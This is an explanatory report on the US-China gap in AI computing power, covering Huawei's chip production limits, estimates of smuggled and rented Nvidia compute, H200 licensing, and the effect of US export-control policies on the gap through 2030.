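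iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Huawei has also trained models on its own Ascend chips, but the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand of them. But Epoch AI found that more than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

Keeping thousands of Ascend chips working together for weeks seems to be a bigger problem than the chips themselves. In DeepSeek's tests, the Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, which Epoch AI calculates is about 80% of the 910C's theoretical maximum. An H100 reaches 70% to 75% of its own maximum on comparable arithmetic.

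CANN will probably improve. Chinese developers have few alternatives, and each one that ports a model to Ascend finds bugs for Huawei to fix. Huawei has also released much of CANN as open source and changed the design of the 950 so that it can run CUDA-style code. Better software could bring large gains. In SemiAnalysis tests, the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as much text with one serving program as with another. But Nvidia's customers can make similar improvements, and even a fivefold gain for Huawei alone would close only part of a 26-fold gap.

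### Stacked chips and lithography

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have EUV machines of its own until after 2030. Until then, SMIC will probably be limited to processes roughly equivalent to 5 nm. Huawei's way around this limit is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of logic on top of another. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many can fit above each square millimeter. Signals also travel less distance, because some can go straight up or down instead of across the die.

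Huawei is trying stacking in phones first. It reports that its 2026 phone chip, which is partly stacked, has 54% more transistors per square millimeter than the previous one. Huawei also claims 41% less power use and a 13% higher clock speed, but a phone can't have both at once because they come from different settings. The first stacked Ascend isn't due until 2030.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because their dies are larger and run hotter. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone-chip dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. If Huawei bonded dies without testing them first, both dies would work in 49% of the phone stacks (0.7²) but in only about 1% of the large ones (0.12²). Testing dies before bonding would avoid much of this waste, but each stack would still use two good dies.

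Stacking does more for the power of each chip than for China's total compute, because two layers of logic take about twice as much wafer area as one. If SMIC's wafer supply became the limit, Huawei would end up with fewer, faster chips. Stacking would help more if memory remained the limit, because Huawei could pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory.

China has some advantages in stacking logic. Its packaging companies are experienced, the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in a similar way, and US controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. But Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic too, in its 2028 Feynman chips, using a 1.6 nm process. Feynman would have almost four times the transistor density of the Ascend chips made that year.

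### Electricity and state money

Cheap and plentiful electricity could help China run a larger number of less efficient chips. China doesn't currently have enough chips for this to matter much. At the 2.1 kilowatts per H100e estimated for Horinger, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

Electricity could matter more by slowing the United States. The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 would need about 25 gigawatts if they were only as efficient as OpenAI's 2025 fleet, though newer chips should need considerably less. If American companies can't connect their chips to enough power, the gap in working compute will be smaller than the gap in chip production. But they can put data centers in other countries and still own the chips.

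The Chinese government can also cover losses that would deter a private company. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's 7 nm dies worked, compared with 90% at TSMC, and that SMIC depended on state support. China's latest national chip fund, launched in 2024, has $47 billion and has put $2 billion into CXMT. But Nvidia's three HBM suppliers plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, and SMIC can't buy an EUV machine at any price while the export controls hold.

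### How fast Huawei would have to grow

The following calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates but isn't Epoch AI's own. To close a 26-fold gap in annual production between 2026 and 2030, Huawei would have to grow faster than Nvidia every year by a factor of

$$26^{1/4} \approx 2.3$$

Nvidia's output is itself on course to roughly double each year, from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Huawei's output would therefore have to grow almost fivefold each year:

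| Scenario, 2026–2030 | Growth in Huawei's output per year |
|---|---|
| Parity in 2030, if Nvidia keeps its projected pace | 4.7× |
| Parity in 2030, if Nvidia stops growing after 2028 | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei | 1.9–2.1× |

In the optimistic case, Huawei grows about as fast as Nvidia and the gap stays about the same. If Nvidia kept doubling through 2030, it would be making 24 to 36 times as much compute as Huawei.

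That comparison is a little unfair to Huawei, because its 2026 output includes chips with foreign HBM or slower memory, while the 2030 case counts only chips with Chinese HBM. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM is about 120,000 H100e in 2026. To reach 12 to 18 million by 2030, it would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 to 3.5 each year. Nvidia's lead over this part of Huawei's production would then shrink from nearly 200-fold to between 24- and 36-fold.

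If both companies kept growing at those rates after 2030, Huawei would catch Nvidia between about 2036 and 2039. If Nvidia's output instead stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei would catch up by 2032. The 2036 to 2039 estimate is probably too early if Nvidia keeps doubling, because Huawei's fastest growth comes from starting with almost no Chinese HBM, and tripling an output of 18 million H100e would be much harder than tripling one of 120,000.

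## Chips and computing power from abroad, and how US policy changes the gap

Those catch-up dates assume that China has only the chips it makes itself, but by ChinaTalk's count, about two-thirds of the compute that Chinese companies can use comes from American chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rent abroad. The US government can expand or restrict each of these sources much faster than China can build a chip industry, so US policy may matter more than Huawei's factories over the next few years.

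### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute, excluding rented chips. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and once from sales to buyers in China, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

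On the supply side, Epoch AI added up the chips allegedly diverted in court cases and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The company's cofounder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, seems to have about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips in its data centers than it imported. Epoch AI discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then guessed that 25% of smuggling comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million).

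Epoch AI also estimated the total from the buyers' end, multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added roughly a fifth for chips that never pass through a dealer and got 700,000 H100e (230,000 to 2.3 million). The final figure averages this estimate with the supply-side one, giving the supply side more weight. It is still closer to the higher of the two estimates, because averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median.

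The two methods roughly agree, but each has a range that spans a factor of nine or ten, so their estimates were very likely to overlap. Public documents don't narrow the range much. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data and found about $15 million worth of restricted chips, while the alleged diversions run to billions of dollars. ChinaTalk's estimate of about 450,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because it assumes older chips. Epoch AI counts only 23% more chips but 47% more compute.

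Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, or about 3% of the world's compute, would raise the Chinese share to about 8%, with a range of 7% to 13% depending on the estimate of smuggling.

Trade statistics suggest that the smuggling is large and continuing. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the same compute per dollar as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e.

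SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If those chips use as much power per H100e as OpenAI's fleet, that is about 1.4 million H100e, twice Epoch AI's median. But the report was written in December 2026, so its total probably includes most of a year that Epoch AI's does not. It finds at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026 alone, or roughly 620,000 H100e at the Supermicro ratio. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for earlier years gives about 1.3 million, so the two estimates may not conflict.

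Nanos and colleagues call the public trade data "infallible", which is too strong. China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does, but China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where the server was shipped. A legal server that travels through Malaysia would therefore create the same mismatch as a smuggled one. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the US doesn't restrict. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Some could be licensed H200 servers, which cost about as much, though licensed sales have been small. Smugglers also lie on customs forms. In October 2026 Malaysia seized $12.2 million of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2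 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

### Licensed sales

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so each one counts as 1 H100e. BIS issued the detailed rule on January 13, 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

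Few sales have followed, and Beijing has discouraged purchases. In December 2026, Rhodium Group published a scenario in which the US government withdraws the licenses, so they still seem to be in force.

McGuire thought China's refusal to import the weaker H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But when China was later offered a better chip, it still bought few, which suggests that Beijing is more serious about self-reliance than McGuire expected. People inside China also disagree about whether to buy foreign chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp, which argues that Chinese AI will fall badly behind without the best foreign chips.

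If Beijing changed its mind, the effect could be very large. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales alone would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Based on Epoch AI's later estimates, those sales would raise the compute China gains from Huawei and Nvidia in 2026 from 880,000 H100e to about 3.9 million, and shrink the 26-fold production gap to between five- and six-fold. McGuire calculated that if four Chinese companies split the 3 million chips equally, each could build a data center three times as powerful as the largest then operating. The largest sites have grown since, and a data center with 750,000 H200s would now have about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2.

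The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worked out the US-China ratio for a range of policies. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) measures chips in B300 equivalents. It assumes that US companies will design 6.89 million of them in 2026, that China will make 0.167 million, and that American buyers get 75% of the US-designed chips that don't go to China. If China obtains $x$ million of those chips and total production can't expand, then

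$$\text{US advantage} = \frac{0.75\,(6.89 - x)}{0.167 + x}$$

With no chip sales to China and no smuggling, the US advantage is 31-fold. If smugglers take 4% of US output ($x = 0.276$), it falls to 11-fold, because China makes so few chips of its own that even a small share of US output multiplies its total.

| Chips going to China in 2026 | US advantage in compute made that year |
|---|---|
| None | 31× |
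| Smuggled chips only, 4% of US output | 11–12× |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 3.3–4.0× |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.7–2.4× |
| Large sales by all US chip companies | 1.6× to a Chinese lead of 1.1× |

The higher US figure in each row assumes that chipmakers can produce extra chips to replace those that go to China. The last three rows are for the B30A, a half-sized version of Nvidia's B300 that Trump decided not to let Nvidia sell to China.

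Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates the US advantage in AI compute if H200 sales to China were unlimited. It assumes that Chinese companies would spend the same money but get only 70% as much compute for it, that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue. Under these assumptions, the US advantage would be 1.3-fold to 4.0-fold. If American companies learned to use the Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, it would be 2.1-fold to 6.7-fold.

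These scenarios misjudged Chinese demand for H200s. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to want the chips badly and thought Beijing had no reason to stop them, since no Chinese chip was as good. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the institute estimated that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if sales were unlimited. Carnegie argued that the number sold matters more than whether the US permits sales at all. With few licensed sales, 2026 has been closest to the row with only smuggled chips. The 4% in that row may be too high, because it comes to about 1 million H100e by the institute's conversion, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. At half that rate of smuggling, the formula gives about a 17-fold advantage.

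### Rented compute

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. Neither ownership records nor customs data show who uses a chip, so ChinaTalk's estimate of just over 1 million H100 equivalents is very rough. The US Bureau of Industry and Security gave no figure when it moved to restrict these rentals, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

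Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs that Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This doesn't establish whether the chips were smuggled or rented, because a model trained on either would look the same.

Megaspeed may have supplied China through both smuggling and rental. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of renting chips to Chinese customers. If the 86,000 chips are the same mix of models as the missing ones, they would equal about 190,000 H100e, so Megaspeed could account for almost a fifth of ChinaTalk's rental estimate.

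Renting computing power abroad was generally legal until a new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen before.

The rule works by controlling the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a license to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a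 chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That is less than 1% of the compute at Horinger. The rule counts linked data centers together, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across several of them. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

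The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which should make smuggling harder. American companies can still ship to their own data centers there if the exporter files reports.

The rules have some large gaps. Stan notes that they exempt the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

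Even so, suppliers seem to be taking the rule seriously. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

On November 23 the Commerce Department also put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its Entity List, so exporters now need a license to supply them with US technology. Press reports say BIS had stalled the Megaspeed listing for months. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned on November 23.

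### Two policies and the gap in 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how far apart two US policies would leave the countries. Under regulated access, Chinese companies could rent American chips, but only through the big US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US would close off renting and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licenses. The research firm compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies:

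| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If American compute in 2027 is about the same under both policies, Chinese companies would have about 40% less compute under strict enforcement than under regulated access (1 − 7/12).

These ratios are all well below the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production, mostly because they count different things. If 75% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to American companies, as the Institute for Progress assumes, the gap falls to about 20-fold. Adding some 620,000 H100e of smuggled chips to Huawei's output brings it below 12-fold, even without counting other Chinese chipmakers or rented compute. Rhodium Group also compares stocks, which include chips China bought before the controls tightened. It leaves out compute that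 American companies own abroad, and it would count any compute that Chinese companies rent in the United States on both sides.

The results that assume strong Chinese chipmaking look optimistic. Even in Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, if Nvidia kept doubling its output, it would make 14 to 22 times as much compute in 2030 as all Chinese chip designers combined. For the gap to narrow to 5-fold under strict enforcement, China would probably have to exceed Epoch's optimistic case, or American growth would have to slow.

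Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House will keep the US from fully committing to either.

Supporters of strict enforcement, including Anthropic, want to use the American lead while it lasts. They think AI may be able to build its own successors soon, perhaps within months, and that whoever develops such AI first could gain a decisive advantage. Some of them also want American labs to slow down for safety, which they think the US can risk only if China slows down too. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the compute advantage will last only if policy preserves it, and that recent policy has been inadequate.

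Huang and others expect AI to improve more gradually. They would rather keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, which earns money now and might give Washington leverage later.

Beijing's own choices weaken that argument. In *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that China buys American chips to learn from them and intends to replace them. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so American chips would add to China's supply without displacing Huawei's. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the US would sell only chips no better than those China can already mass-produce, and would limit the number sold.

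If Huang is right that strict controls would turn weak Chinese chipmaking into strong, Rhodium Group's table gives a 5-fold gap in 2030 under strict enforcement and the same gap under regulated access, where Chinese chipmaking would stay weak. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a much larger lead in 2027 than regulated access would. How much that larger lead matters depends on whether AI advances as quickly as Anthropic expects. If Huang is wrong and Chinese chipmaking stays weak under both policies, the 2030 gap is 17-fold under strict enforcement and 5-fold under regulated access.
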